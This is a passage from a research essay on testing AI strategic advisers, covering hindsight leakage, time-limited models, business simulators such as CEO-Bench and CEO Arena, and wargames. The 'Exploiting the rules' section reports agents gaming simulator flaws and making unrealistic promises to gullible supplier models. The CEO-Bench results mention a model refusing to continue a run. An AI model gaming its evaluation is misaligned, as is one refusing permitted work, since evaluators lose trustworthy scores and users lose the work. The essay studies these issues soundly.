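Test questions can contain hints even for a model that remembers nothing. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows the test is taking place in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and nobody could have confirmed a yes before then. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and 10% in another, gave away their answers in similar ways. Collections of past decisions have a related flaw. For example, business schools tend to write case studies about companies that later did something remarkable, so an adviser could guess that a small online bookshop's bold plan paid off.

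Search tools are a larger source of leaks. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, took 393 old forecasting questions and told Google to return only pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. Some websites had updated old pages without changing the date. Others showed new headlines beside old articles. For example, a 2016 article about North Korean missiles appeared beside news of a launch in December 2023. On 93 questions where the search had found the answer, a model's Brier score was 0.24 when it read only pages without leaks and 0.11 when it read the pages with strong leaks.

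Today's search engines rank old pages using later knowledge, so removing every page published after the decision would not keep hindsight out of the test. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and excluded everything after 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic. A person or model writing a briefing can also select old facts based on what happened later.

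### Frontier Autolab

Ghosh (2026), in *Frontier Autolab*, examined these problems by replaying strategic decisions. AI models play the staff of one firm, which must reinvent itself in each of nine periods from 1990 to 2040. In each period, three departments write memos from a dated briefing, a "Red Team" attacks their proposals, and a board decides what the company should become. For the six periods that begin between 1990 and 2020, a judge then reveals what really happened and scores the decision on five criteria. The judge also writes the lessons the firm carries forward and the briefing for the next period.

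Ghosh ran the sequence four times, which produced 24 decisions to score against history. In all 24, the judge rated the firm's recognition of the coming technology above its choice of what to build, by an average of 1.9 points out of 10. For example, a 1996 memo in one run proposed ranking search results by users' clicks, but the board built an exchange for business documents. Real companies often make this mistake, seeing a new technology coming but staying close to what they already do. However, both the judge and the models that wrote the memos already had information about the later success of search engines.

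One of the judge's five criteria was hindsight, scored so that 10 meant no leakage, and the average for each run was between 5.2 and 7.3. Total scores, out of 100, rose by 1.4 to 2.6 points per period. The firm may have learned from experience, or the models may have retained more information from training about recent technology than about the early 1990s. The second explanation is consistent with the hindsight scores, which tended to be worse for decisions with higher totals (a correlation of −0.58 within runs).

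These measurements of leakage are weak. They rest on the opinions of a judge that was the same model as the players in every run, and the later runs probably had access to records of the first. The judge's briefings also leaked knowledge of later events. One briefing for January 1990 featured a 1989 proposal for linked documents by a researcher at the physics laboratory CERN. The proposal existed by then, but it was probably featured in such a short briefing partly because it later became the World Wide Web.

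The firm with the highest average score against history never released a product. Its Red Team set numerical conditions for every investment, and the board ran small trials for fifty simulated years. Ghosh explains that the scoring rewarded discipline and avoiding hindsight, but did not measure whether the firm had reached the profitable part of the market. The proposed remedies include using a judge from a different model family and setting decisions either in an invented history or after the model's training cutoff.

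### Models trained only on old text

A more thorough remedy is to train a model only on text from before the decision, as several research groups have done. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) built one with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and said in *Introducing talkie* that it was the largest such model they knew of. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model a little over half that size and compares it with others.

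| Model | Parameters | Where the training text ends |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | Several versions, 1913 to 1946 |
| PIT | 4 billion | Yearly versions, the latest 2024 |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | Yearly versions, 2013 to 2024 |

Other languages have such models too, including Polish from before 1918 in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) and classical Chinese from before 1840 in *Lüshi-1840* (2026).

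All these models are small by current standards, and the historical ones are not very capable. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie scored 56% and TypewriterLM 43% on a multiple-choice test of school science, while a modern model with only 4 billion parameters scored 77%. Talkie could correctly date and explain 34.5% of the historical events it was asked about from before its cutoff, and TypewriterLM at most 6.2%. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that historical models were the best at assigning high probability to answers that fit the period, but could not compete with commercial models at writing their own answers.

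Old text is scarce, and machine transcription introduces many errors. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Keeping later facts out of the training data is also difficult. Talkie learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in their own model to long-running publications that the library had catalogued under the year the series began.

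Levine and colleagues estimate that enough text from before 1931 exists to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which came out in 2022. We could therefore learn little about the best advisers of 2026 from replays with such a model. A good result would show that some strategic skill is possible without hindsight. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) similarly treat their time-limited models' accuracy as a lower bound on what is predictable. A poor result might show only that the model was weak.

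An evaluator could instead test a leading model on decisions that people made after its release. Paleka and colleagues consider the release date safer than the stated training cutoff, because a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 seemed to know about a meeting in November. But few strategic decisions produce results before a newer model replaces the one under test.

### The option nobody took

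Even if a model had a perfect cutoff, a neutral briefing and the ability of the best current systems, the missing counterfactual would limit the replay. The model could prove superior to the leaders of the time only when it recommended something they did not do, and history contains no result for those options.

Historians and political scientists have long argued about what would have happened in such cases. James Fearon argued in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (1991) that anyone who says a cause mattered in a single case is also claiming that events would have gone differently without it, and should defend that claim openly. General principles and known facts should support the predicted consequence, and the imagined change must be compatible with everything else the argument assumes, a condition philosophers call cotenability. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin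 set out six criteria in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996): clarity, cotenability, minimal rewriting of history, consistency with theory, consistency with statistics, and implications that researchers can test elsewhere.

The Cuban missile crisis shows how far such criteria can settle an argument. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy blockaded the island, and within a week of his announcement the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. His military chiefs had wanted to bomb the island. If an AI adviser given the same papers had also recommended an air strike, the argument would be over whether its advice would have led to nuclear war.

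The question needs to define both the strike and "nuclear war" more precisely. The strike could be a raid on the missile sites alone or a much larger attack followed by an invasion, and "nuclear war" could mean the use of one battlefield weapon or the destruction of cities. An air strike requires little rewriting of history, because Kennedy leaned towards one on the first day of the crisis. A victory for Richard Nixon in the 1960 election would change so much that the missiles might never have reached Cuba.

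Cotenability is harder to satisfy. Someone who thinks the strike would have been safe might argue that Khrushchev feared war too much to retaliate. But that argument holds only if Soviet commanders in Cuba would have waited for his orders, even if bombing had cut their communications with Moscow. Established theories conflict. Deterrence theory suggests that the Soviet Union would have held back because it had far fewer long-range nuclear weapons, while research on military organisations suggests that local officers might have escalated without permission. Statistics are little help because governments have rarely bombed the troops of a nuclear-armed rival.

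Searching for testable implications has been more productive. If Soviet forces in Cuba could have started a nuclear war, archives should show that they had suitable weapons and some freedom to use them. After the Cold War, researchers learned that these forces had nearly 100 battlefield nuclear weapons, whose presence American intelligence had not confirmed, and that Moscow had forbidden their use without its permission. An invasion now looks more dangerous than Kennedy's military chiefs supposed, but nobody can show whether Soviet commanders would have obeyed that order under attack. A modern language model's training data includes information about these weapons, so the model might advise against an attack for a reason that was unavailable to anyone in Washington.

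Such criteria can expose a bad argument about an untried option, but they cannot show what would have happened. Detailed arguments can also mislead. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow found that experts thought a more violent end to the missile crisis had been more likely after they considered specific ways it could have happened. An AI system that can write a detailed scenario for any option could make its recommendation seem better without adding evidence.

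A replay can still test an adviser's forecasts about the option that the leaders chose. An evaluator could ask the adviser whether Soviet ships carrying weapons would try to cross Kennedy's blockade line. The ships turned back, so the evaluator can check the answer. This tests the adviser's understanding of Khrushchev if the adviser has not read about the crisis, but it does not show what Khrushchev would have done after an air strike.

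## Business simulations

A business simulation is a program that calculates how customers, costs and rivals respond to a manager's decisions. Business schools have taught with such games since the 1950s, and AI researchers now use them to compare language models. An evaluator can run a simulated company from any starting position under each of two options and observe both potential outcomes, Y(a) and Y(b), hundreds of times. This is impossible with a real decision, since nobody can rerun the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 with an air strike. A simulation also covers years of trading in hours, so the results can arrive before a newer model replaces the one under test. However, the simulation's designers chose how its market works, and a real market may behave differently.

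### Giving two strategies the same luck

Luck also affects simulated companies, because the program generates events such as recessions at random. A number called the seed determines these random events. If two strategies are run from the same seed, both companies face the same recession in the same month, so the evaluator is less likely to mistake good luck for a good strategy.

The benefit follows from the formula for the variance of a difference. If A and B are the results of the two strategies,

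Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance is zero with separate seeds but usually positive with a shared seed, because a boom then helps both companies. If both results have variance σ² and the correlation between them is ρ, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ).

Suppose profits under each strategy have a standard deviation of $2 million, and strategy A earns $0.5 million more than B on average. An evaluator who runs the strategies with separate random seeds needs 128 pairs of runs before the expected difference is twice its standard error. If the two runs in each pair share a seed and their profits have a correlation of 0.9, 13 pairs are enough.

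Sharing a seed can also make a comparison worse. If A bets on a high oil price and B on a low one, every price shock helps one company and hurts the other. With a correlation of −0.5, the evaluator would need 192 pairs, and separate seeds would be better.

Two runs with the same seed can still face different random events, because the program draws its random numbers in order from a single list. If the company in run A hires an extra salesperson and the program draws a number to set his ability, every later event in that run uses the next number in the list, and the two companies no longer face the same recession. Designers avoid this by separating the random numbers for different events. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates firms that buy AI tools and insurance against the tools' failures. In the version where firms choose by fixed rules, it calculates each random number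 from the seed, the type of decision, the firm and a counter, so an extra draw in one place leaves the others unchanged.

### Subtracting luck in poker

Card players adopted the same idea long before computers. In duplicate bridge, every table plays the same deals, and each pair is scored against other pairs who held the same cards. Carnegie Mellon University used a version of this in 2017, when its poker program Libratus played 120,000 hands against four professionals. The professionals worked in pairs, with partners playing the same deals against Libratus from opposite sides, so neither the humans nor the program could win the match just by receiving better cards.

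Duplicate play leaves some luck in the results. One player may fold early while her partner stays in until the last card, so a lucky final card affects only one of the two hands. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2018) removed more of the luck with AIVAT, a method that estimates how much each player had and subtracts it.

Suppose one card is still to come. There is a 1/4 chance of a good card, which would make a player's position worth about $140. Any other card would make it worth about −$20. Before the deal, the position is worth 0.25 × 140 − 0.75 × 20 = $20 on average. If the good card comes, the player has gained $120 by luck, so AIVAT subtracts $120 from her final result. If it does not come, she has lost $40 by luck, so AIVAT adds $40. The average correction is 0.25 × (−120) + 0.75 × 40 = 0.

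The average correction is zero even if the estimates of $140 and −$20 are badly wrong, because the estimates are weighted by the true probabilities of the cards. Bad estimates therefore remove less noise but do not favour either player. When the evaluator knows a program's strategy, AIVAT corrects for the program's own random choices in the same way. If the program bluffs 30% of the time, AIVAT subtracts the luck of having bluffed on the right occasion.

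Burch and colleagues found that AIVAT, a method for reducing the effect of luck on performance estimates, could cut the number of poker hands an evaluator needs by more than a factor of ten. In 2016 the program DeepStack played 44,852 hands against professionals and won by about half a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets), a margin a little over four standard errors from zero. Applying AIVAT hardly changed the estimated margin but shrank its standard error, so that the margin was more than 20 standard errors from zero.

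The designer of a business simulator could also use AIVAT, since the program contains the probability of every chance event. If a research project could take between 30 and 90 days and happens to finish in 35, an evaluator could subtract the estimated value of finishing early from the result. Nobody knows such probabilities for a real company, so AIVAT would not have helped judge Intel's decision to leave the memory business.

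### CEO-Bench

CEO-Bench, which researchers at Princeton University released in 2026, gives an AI agent a fictional software company to run for 500 simulated days. According to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, the company begins with no customers and $1 million, and the agent's score is the cash it holds at the end. If the balance falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run stops. The agent has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising, funding research and negotiating with large customers, and it can search 19 tables of company records. It starts each simulated week with no memory of earlier weeks beyond its own notes.

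The market contains 26 customer groups whose preferences the agent cannot see. A customer subscribes only if the price is within her budget and the product seems to meet the quality she requires at that price. Her satisfaction is the gap between the quality she perceives and the quality she requires. The simulator averages it over time, so a bad day affects her behaviour for weeks. Unhappy customers damage the company's reputation, so each dollar of advertising attracts fewer new customers. An agent that cuts spending on support therefore saves money immediately but loses sales later, and it has to infer the connection from complaints and cancellations.

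The market also changes during the run. Customers' preferences drift, the economy expands and contracts, and a rival raises the quality that customers expect. The rival's improvement depends partly on the agent's, so heavy investment in the product provokes a stronger response. The designers found that the task became much easier when they removed the rival.

The designers wrote a baseline policy that uses no AI. It fixes prices, concentrates advertising and product development on a few customer groups, and adjusts computing capacity to recent use. They tried many settings of this policy and kept the one that earned the most.

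The Decoder reported results for fourteen models, each with three runs. Three models ended their best run above $1 million: Claude Fable 5 with $47.15 million, Claude Opus 4.8 with $27.8 million and GPT-5.5 with $21.3 million. Those three runs all beat the simple rule, which earned $15.76 million, but on average the rule beat both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 went bankrupt in its other two runs, so it averaged about $7.1 million. Opus 4.8 never went bankrupt, but it must have averaged less than $10 million, because only Fable 5 finished above the starting cash more than once. Fable 5's record is harder to interpret, because the model refused to continue one run and Opus 4.8 handled some of the requests in the other two.

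In a later version of the results, even the best models failed to beat the rule, although Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 finished above $1 million. Opus 4.8 had beaten the rule in the earlier version. Since the model was the same, its reversal must come from changes to the test or the luck of new runs. Whether AI can beat a simple business rule thus depends on details of the simulator that have little to do with strategy.

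The software through which a model acts also affects its score. The designers used a minimal program that passes the model's commands to the simulator. When they ran leading models through Claude Code and Codex, two commercial coding assistants, the models took fewer actions and earned less. The designers suspect that these assistants' instructions, written for software development, caused the drop. An AI adviser's test results would likewise depend on its instructions and tools as well as the model.

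### Replacing one company's manager

CEO-Bench represents competitors with formulas. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) instead puts eight companies with different AI managers into one market for 500 simulated days. Each company starts with $500,000 and the same resources. Every week, the managers set prices, order stock and decide how much to spend on advertising, research and capacity. Customers choose among the eight companies or buy nothing, so a company may gain sales by taking them from a competitor.

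The researchers first ran the market with all eight models. They then replaced one model at a time with a fixed rule, leaving the other seven in charge of the same companies. This produced nine line-ups. Each ran with the same three seeds, for a total of 27 markets and 216 company results, 24 for each model and 24 for the rule.

A company's score was its final cash plus the resale value of its stock, minus its initial value. GPT-6 Astra gained an average of $116,940, GPT-5.6 Sol $98,440 and Qwen 3.8 Max $8,040. The rule lost an average of $47,300 but did better than the other five models. Two thirds of all the companies lost money, though only 16 went bankrupt.

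The replacements show what would have happened to the company, and to everyone else in the same simulated economy, if a different manager had run the company. The table gives the average effect of using a model instead of the rule, in thousands of dollars.

| Model in place of the rule | Effect on its own company | Total effect on the seven rivals | Effect on the whole market |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +116 | +350 | +467 |
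| GPT-5.6 Sol | +132 | −221 | −90 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +23 | +134 | +157 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −327 | −131 | −458 |

Sol added more to its own company than Astra did, although Astra had the higher average score. The two measures differ because the average covers every line-up a model took part in, while the replacements compare each model with the rule in one company with one set of rivals. An owner choosing a model might care more about the replacement results, but a difference of $15,000 between averages over three seeds is too small to decide the choice.

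Effects on rivals matter more to a government than to an owner. Astra's rivals cut their spending by more than they lost in revenue, whereas Sol's rivals lost more revenue than they saved. Yan and colleagues hypothesize that Sol put more competitive pressure on its rivals. The score leaves out customers' welfare, and higher profits for sellers are not necessarily good for customers.

Fixing the seed does not fix the behaviour of the other managers, which are language models that respond to the information they receive and can respond differently on another occasion. Some of each measured effect is therefore noise. Over five runs, the researchers measured all 56 effects of one model on another and found four that were relatively stable, meaning that the average was larger than the standard deviation. This standard is lenient. If no model affected another and the runs were independent, about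 9% of the pairs, or five out of 56, would still meet it, so all four effects may be due to chance.

The overall pattern has better support. Astra improved on the rule with all three seeds, both for its own company and for the market. The researchers ran all nine line-ups twice more with one of the seeds, and the average over the three runs gave the same full ranking. Individual runs sometimes differed, and Qwen, which made a small profit on average, lost money in some of them.

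### Whether three runs are enough

Three runs are common in these tests because each run can cost hundreds of dollars. Their reliability depends on how much a model's results vary when it faces the same market again. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) tested 18 models in an online-retail simulator where the same sequence of actions always produces the same result, so any variation must come from the agents. Across runs, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max made between $6,290 and $358,790 over five simulated years.

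A range that wide across five results suggests a standard deviation of about $150,000. If two agents' results varied this much and each agent had three runs, their averages would have to differ by about $250,000 for the gap to be twice its standard error. Detecting a difference of $50,000 by the same standard would take more than 70 runs of each agent. *E-Commerce Bench* highlights Qwen3.7-Max for its large swings, so other agents may need fewer runs.

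Erratic results matter to clients as well as evaluators. A company that follows an adviser for ten years gets one trajectory and cannot choose the best of three. Ranking models by their best run, as in the CEO-Bench results above, favours those whose results vary most. If results are normally distributed, the best of three runs is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean.

An evaluator with a limited budget also has to choose between repeating one seed and trying new ones. CEO-Bench gave each model three runs with the same seed. These runs show how much a model's behaviour varies, but not whether its strategy would work in a different economy. A cautious strategy may win with one seed only because that seed contains an early recession.

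Let τ² be the variance, from seed to seed, of the true difference between two strategies. Let ω² be the variance of one agent's results when it repeats the same seed. With S seeds and R runs of each agent per seed, the variance of the estimated average difference is

τ²/S + 2ω²/(SR)

Extra runs with the same seed reduce only the second term. Suppose τ and ω are both $1 million and the evaluator runs each agent 12 times. The standard error is about $1.08 million if all the runs use one seed, and $0.5 million if each uses a different seed. Published scores from a single seed are therefore too little to show which model is better in general, however many times the designers repeat the run.

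### What the simulator rewards

With enough seeds, an evaluator can compare agents' performance in the simulator to almost any precision. Whether the better-performing agent is a good strategist depends on what the simulator's designers chose to reward.

In its best CEO-Bench run, GPT-5.5 kept its customers until the end. In Opus 4.8's best run, it attracted more customers at first but later cut its spending and collected what cash it could, and its customer count fell to zero partway through the simulation. Opus 4.8 ranks higher because it finished with $27.8 million in cash against GPT-5.5's $21.3 million. But a buyer on day 500 would have paid something for GPT-5.5's subscribers, so scoring the value of the company instead of its cash might have reversed the order. Running down a business can be the right decision when its market is dying, but a score based only on final cash can also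 reward it when the business still has a future.

Designers also decide what an agent can do. According to The Decoder, the CEO-Bench researchers illustrated strategic skill with Steve Jobs, who in 1997 cut Apple's range to four kinds of computer when the company was about 90 days from bankruptcy. Apple went on to release the iMac, iPod and iPhone. In CEO-Bench, an agent can choose which customers to serve, but a single quality score represents the product, because the researchers found no reliable way to judge qualitative changes to it. An agent therefore cannot invent a product like the iPhone, and its results don't reflect whether it could come up with one.

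Many of the decisions are also easy to reverse. An agent that sets the wrong price can change it the following week. Choices about capacity and research are closer to strategic decisions because they take weeks or months to have an effect. The final score combines the results of all these decisions with those of hundreds of routine tasks, such as answering customers and ordering stock, so an agent can rank first because it does the routine tasks diligently.

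#### Exploiting the rules

Agents may also find strategies that work only because of a flaw in the simulator. In Vending-Bench, a test from Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine and buys stock by email from suppliers played by another language model. CEO-Bench avoids this arrangement because, according to The Decoder, such suppliers can reward an agent for unrealistic promises. For example, a model might get cheap stock by promising enormous future orders, where a real wholesaler would want a deposit or a credit check. The evaluator might then mistake the resulting high score for skill in negotiation.

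A simulator with fixed rules has no gullible suppliers to exploit, but agents can exploit the rules themselves. If the simulator makes advertising to one customer group unrealistically effective, the best strategy is to find that group and spend everything on it. A stronger model is more likely to find this flaw, which may widen its lead over weaker models even though exploiting the flaw has no value outside the simulator.

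Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026) tried to rule this out in *Business Arena*. Their simulator, built at Alibaba, has an agent run a shop that buys from suppliers and sells to businesses abroad. The products, supplier prices and delivery times come from real Alibaba.com listings, and the researchers set demand cycles and tariffs to match outside data. To check that sound decisions earn more, they compared the intended way of running the shop with strategies that neglect or misuse parts of the simulation. They also stored the program's code and hidden data where the agents could not read them. Such checks are worthwhile, but they catch only the shortcuts the designers think of.

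Pan and colleagues tested 15 models, whose average final wealth ranged from $20,856 to $188,488. About half of all runs lost money. They also wrote strategies that used only information the models could obtain. The best strategy updates its estimates of demand from sales and public data, then uses them to set prices, advertising and stock levels together. It earned more than twice the best model's average.

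This is the closest these simulators come to a contest between AI systems and human experts, and the experts won. The comparison is not quite equal, because people can refine a written strategy over many simulated runs before it counts, as CEO-Bench did with its rule. A model has to learn about the market while trading, like a chief executive in a real market. A fairer test would have experienced managers run the shop live, with the same tools and only one attempt.

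Few people have taken such a test. The human baseline in the original *Vending-Bench* paper (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) came from one person's single run. Without a group of strong human players to compare against, a simulation can show that a model beats another model or a rule, but it cannot show superhuman skill, even at running simulated companies.

### From simulated companies to real ones

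Simulator designers can use real prices and tariffs, but a strategy's result depends on how customers and rivals respond to it. The economist Robert Lucas warned in 1976 that relationships found in past data may break down when policy changes, because people adapt to the new policy. A simulator fitted to ten years of stable prices might reproduce those years perfectly and still be wrong about a price war. Its errors are likely to be largest for unusual strategies, which a superhuman strategist might recommend.

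Evaluators can run the same strategies through several simulators with different assumptions. If strategy A beats B whether customers are loyal or fickle and whether rivals are quick or slow to respond, the advice does not depend on those assumptions. If the order changes, the evaluator has at least learned which fact about the real market to investigate. Agreement among the simulators is weaker evidence when they all leave out the same thing, such as new kinds of product.

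The direct way to measure transfer is to compare people's or models' scores in a simulation with their later results in real work. Some evidence of this kind exists for people. Many employers use assessment centres, where candidates for management jobs spend a day or more on simulated meetings, paperwork and other exercises, often alongside tests and interviews. *Meta-Analysis of Assessment Center Validity* (Gaugler, Rosenthal and colleagues, 1987) combined 50 studies and estimated an average correlation of 0.37 between candidates' ratings and later measures of success, after correcting for statistical distortions. That correlation accounts for about 14% of the variation in later success. Norris and Snyder (1982) and Wolfe and Roberts (1986) studied business games more directly. They followed students for about five years after a game and found mixed results on whether it predicted career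 success.

These studies measured promotions, salaries and supervisors' ratings, which are poor measures of a person's strategic decisions. A correlation among people also may not hold for AI systems. A student who does well in a business game is probably also intelligent and hard-working, and those qualities help in most jobs. A language model may search a database and calculate cash flow very well but be poor at noticing that a partner is about to break a contract. If the simulator tests only the first two skills, its scores could predict success for people but not for models.

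A study of transfer in AI systems would need many models with both simulation scores and real results. If the true correlation were 0.37, detecting it reliably would take about 55 independent models, and models from the same company are not independent. Each test described here compared fewer than 20. The real results would also have to cover a long enough period to be informative. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where models ran real online businesses, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first without making a sale. Every business lost money over the 77 hours, and Astra's lost the least.

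Simulators could test advice more directly than they do now. In the tests above, the AI system runs the company, so its score combines the quality of its strategy with the quality of its execution. An evaluator could instead save a simulated company on day 100, ask several advisers whether it should enter a new market, and copy the company for each answer. The same manager, human or AI, would then run every copy with the same random seeds. Repeating this across many companies and several simulators would measure the value of the advice separately from its execution. The evaluator could also directly compare an AI adviser with a panel of experienced executives, who would spend an hour on each decision instead of running a company for 500 days.

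## Wargames and crisis simulations

Armed forces have simulated strategic decisions for two centuries. In a wargame, people or AI systems decide what each side in an imaginary conflict does, so an evaluator can try an option that no leader took. She could run the Cuban missile crisis ten times with a blockade and ten times with an air strike. She would learn something about the real crisis only if the players reacted much as Kennedy and Khrushchev would have and the game gave their moves realistic consequences.

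### Players, moves and adjudication

The designers of a wargame write a scenario and give each team a role, goals and some of the information. The teams choose their moves, either in turn or at the same time, and may negotiate first. The next step is adjudication, which means deciding what the moves cause. The teams then learn what they could realistically observe of the new situation, and the next turn begins. After the last turn, players and designers usually discuss why the teams acted as they did.

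In wargames with fixed rules, players can make only the moves that the rules allow, and tables, dice or a computer program determine the consequences. In open-ended games, players can propose almost anything, and an umpire judges what would happen. Prussian officers used dice and casualty tables in their game of 1824, but by the 1870s many preferred an experienced umpire because the tables made play so slow. Army War College's War Room (2026) describes teaching games whose strict rules detached the scenario from reality and distracted students from the lesson. A few of the college's classes have tried simpler games in which a language model speeds up adjudication.

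An umpire's opinions can matter more than the players' skill. In a matrix game, a common open-ended format, a player states an action, the effect she wants and the reasons it should work. Her opponents give reasons why it should fail, and the umpire sets a probability and rolls dice. A plan that needs five actions in a row to succeed works 8% of the time if the umpire gives each action a 60% chance (0.6⁵), but 17% of the time if a more sympathetic umpire gives each a 70% chance (0.7⁵).

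In May 1942, Japanese officers rehearsed their planned attack on Midway in a wargame. An umpire rolled dice for a raid by land-based American bombers and announced nine hits on the Japanese carriers. Admiral Ugaki, who was running the game, reduced the hits to three and later returned a sunken carrier to play. In the real battle a month later, planes from American carriers sank four Japanese carriers, and land-based bombers hit none. People usually tell this story as a warning against wishful thinking, though Ugaki's ruling on the bombers was closer to what happened than the dice were. One battle can't show whether nine hits was a reasonable estimate.

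### Whether wargames predict

The best-known evidence that wargames can predict real wars comes from the US Naval War College, which played more than 300 games between the world wars, over a hundred of them about a war with Japan. Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet from 1941, said afterwards that the games had prepared the navy for everything except the kamikaze attacks. Early games exposed the flaw in sending the fleet straight across the Pacific, where it tended to arrive weakened and far from any base. By the mid-1930s, planners favoured advancing from island to island, as the navy later did.

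Nimitz overstated how well the games had anticipated the war. They concentrated on a great gun battle between battleships, which never took place in the form the players expected. They paid much less attention to submarine attacks on merchant ships, although such attacks sank more than half of Japan's merchant tonnage. They also gave little warning of Japan's skill with torpedoes at night, which helped it sink four Allied cruisers in a single battle off Guadalcanal. Among more than a hundred simulated wars, some were bound to resemble the real one, and nobody had written down beforehand which were the most likely. The games may still have been worth playing, since officers can learn from simulating a war that never happens.

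Kesten Green's *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations* (2002) tested how well people could predict the outcomes of six real disputes, such as a nurses' pay claim. Participants read disguised descriptions and picked the actual decision from a short list. Game theorists were right 37% of the time, and students using their own judgement 28%. When groups of students instead acted out the parties' roles and negotiated, they reached the actual decision 64% of the time. This is good evidence that interaction reveals things that people miss when thinking alone. But none of the disputes was a war, and students probably imitate nurses and managers better than they imitate foreign dictators. The study also tested only predictions of what the parties would decide, and did not assess what they should have decided.

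Games about combat also need a way to predict who wins each battle. In *The Base of Sand Problem* (1991), Paul Davis and Donald Blumenthal of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, warned that the Pentagon was relying more and more on combat models with weak scientific foundations. Software had improved much faster than knowledge of combat, and they wanted far more empirical research on battles.

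A simple model shows why this matters. During the First World War, the engineer Frederick Lanchester suggested that each side's rate of loss in modern combat is proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. If A and B are the sizes of the two forces and a and b are their effectiveness per soldier, then

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

and the quantity aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. Suppose 1,000 soldiers fight 800 to the finish. If both sides are equally effective, the larger force wins with √(1,000² − 800²) = 600 survivors, a loss of 400. If the smaller force is 50% more effective per soldier, the larger one still wins but loses 800. If the smaller force is only a twentieth as effective, the larger one loses 16. Effectiveness depends on training, morale and leadership, which are hard to measure before a war.

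The 1991 war against Iraq tested such models. Before it began, Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution used his own model of ground combat to project between about 3,000 and 16,000 American casualties. Fewer than 150 Americans died in battle and fewer than 500 were wounded, so even his lowest figure was about five times too high. Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that American technology had been so deadly because the Iraqis made serious mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly. He drew on a computer reconstruction of one tank battle, in which American losses rose sharply when analysts corrected the Iraqi mistakes. One war is a small sample, but an adviser who used the standard models would have greatly overestimated American casualties and might have recommended against fighting for that reason.

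### AI in games with fixed rules

A game with fixed rules avoids disputes about adjudication, so a series of matches can establish who plays it best. In the board game Stratego, each player has 40 pieces of various ranks and can't see the rank of an opponent's piece until it fights. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, a Google DeepMind program that reached the top three on an online platform but was not clearly better than the best human players.

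Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, report that their program Ataraxos reached a "vastly superhuman level" at Stratego for a few thousand dollars. InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026) says it learned from 163 million games against itself, about 1/34 as many as the earlier program DeepNash needed. One neural network learned to play, and another learned to guess the hidden pieces from how they had moved. During a match, Ataraxos generates plausible arrangements of the opponent's pieces, simulates the results of its candidate moves and uses them to choose a move.

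Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, one loss and four draws, according to its game archive. If the two were evenly matched, Ataraxos would win at least 15 of the 16 decisive games in only about one in 3,900 such series. Niemeijer also had an advantage, because Ataraxos played a fixed strategy and he could look for its weaknesses from one game to the next.

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program to play Generals.io, a real-time online war game. Training took seven days on four graphics processors. The program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

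MIT News' *With most information hidden, the game Stratego had stumped AI—until now* reports a suggestion that Ataraxos, a Stratego-playing AI, could one day help decision-makers with real problems that involve hidden information. The methods may well be useful, but Stratego hides much less than a real opponent does. Both players start with identical sets of pieces, so each has to work out only where the other's pieces are. Kennedy, by contrast, did not know everything the Soviet forces in Cuba had. Ataraxos could also practise 163 million times under the rules it would later play by, and nobody can practise for a crisis that way.

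#### Cicero as an adviser

The board game Diplomacy is closer to statecraft. Seven players control the powers of Europe before the First World War, negotiate in private and then reveal their orders at the same time. Fixed rules determine the results without dice, but players need allies and can betray them. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games against people, most of whom did not suspect they were playing a machine, and scored more than twice the human average.

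In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024), Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues turned Cicero into an adviser. It suggested moves and messages, which the human players could use or ignore. The researchers ran a dozen games with novices and experienced players, varying the kind of advice each player received. Some of the advice helped novices compete with experienced players and occasionally surpass them.

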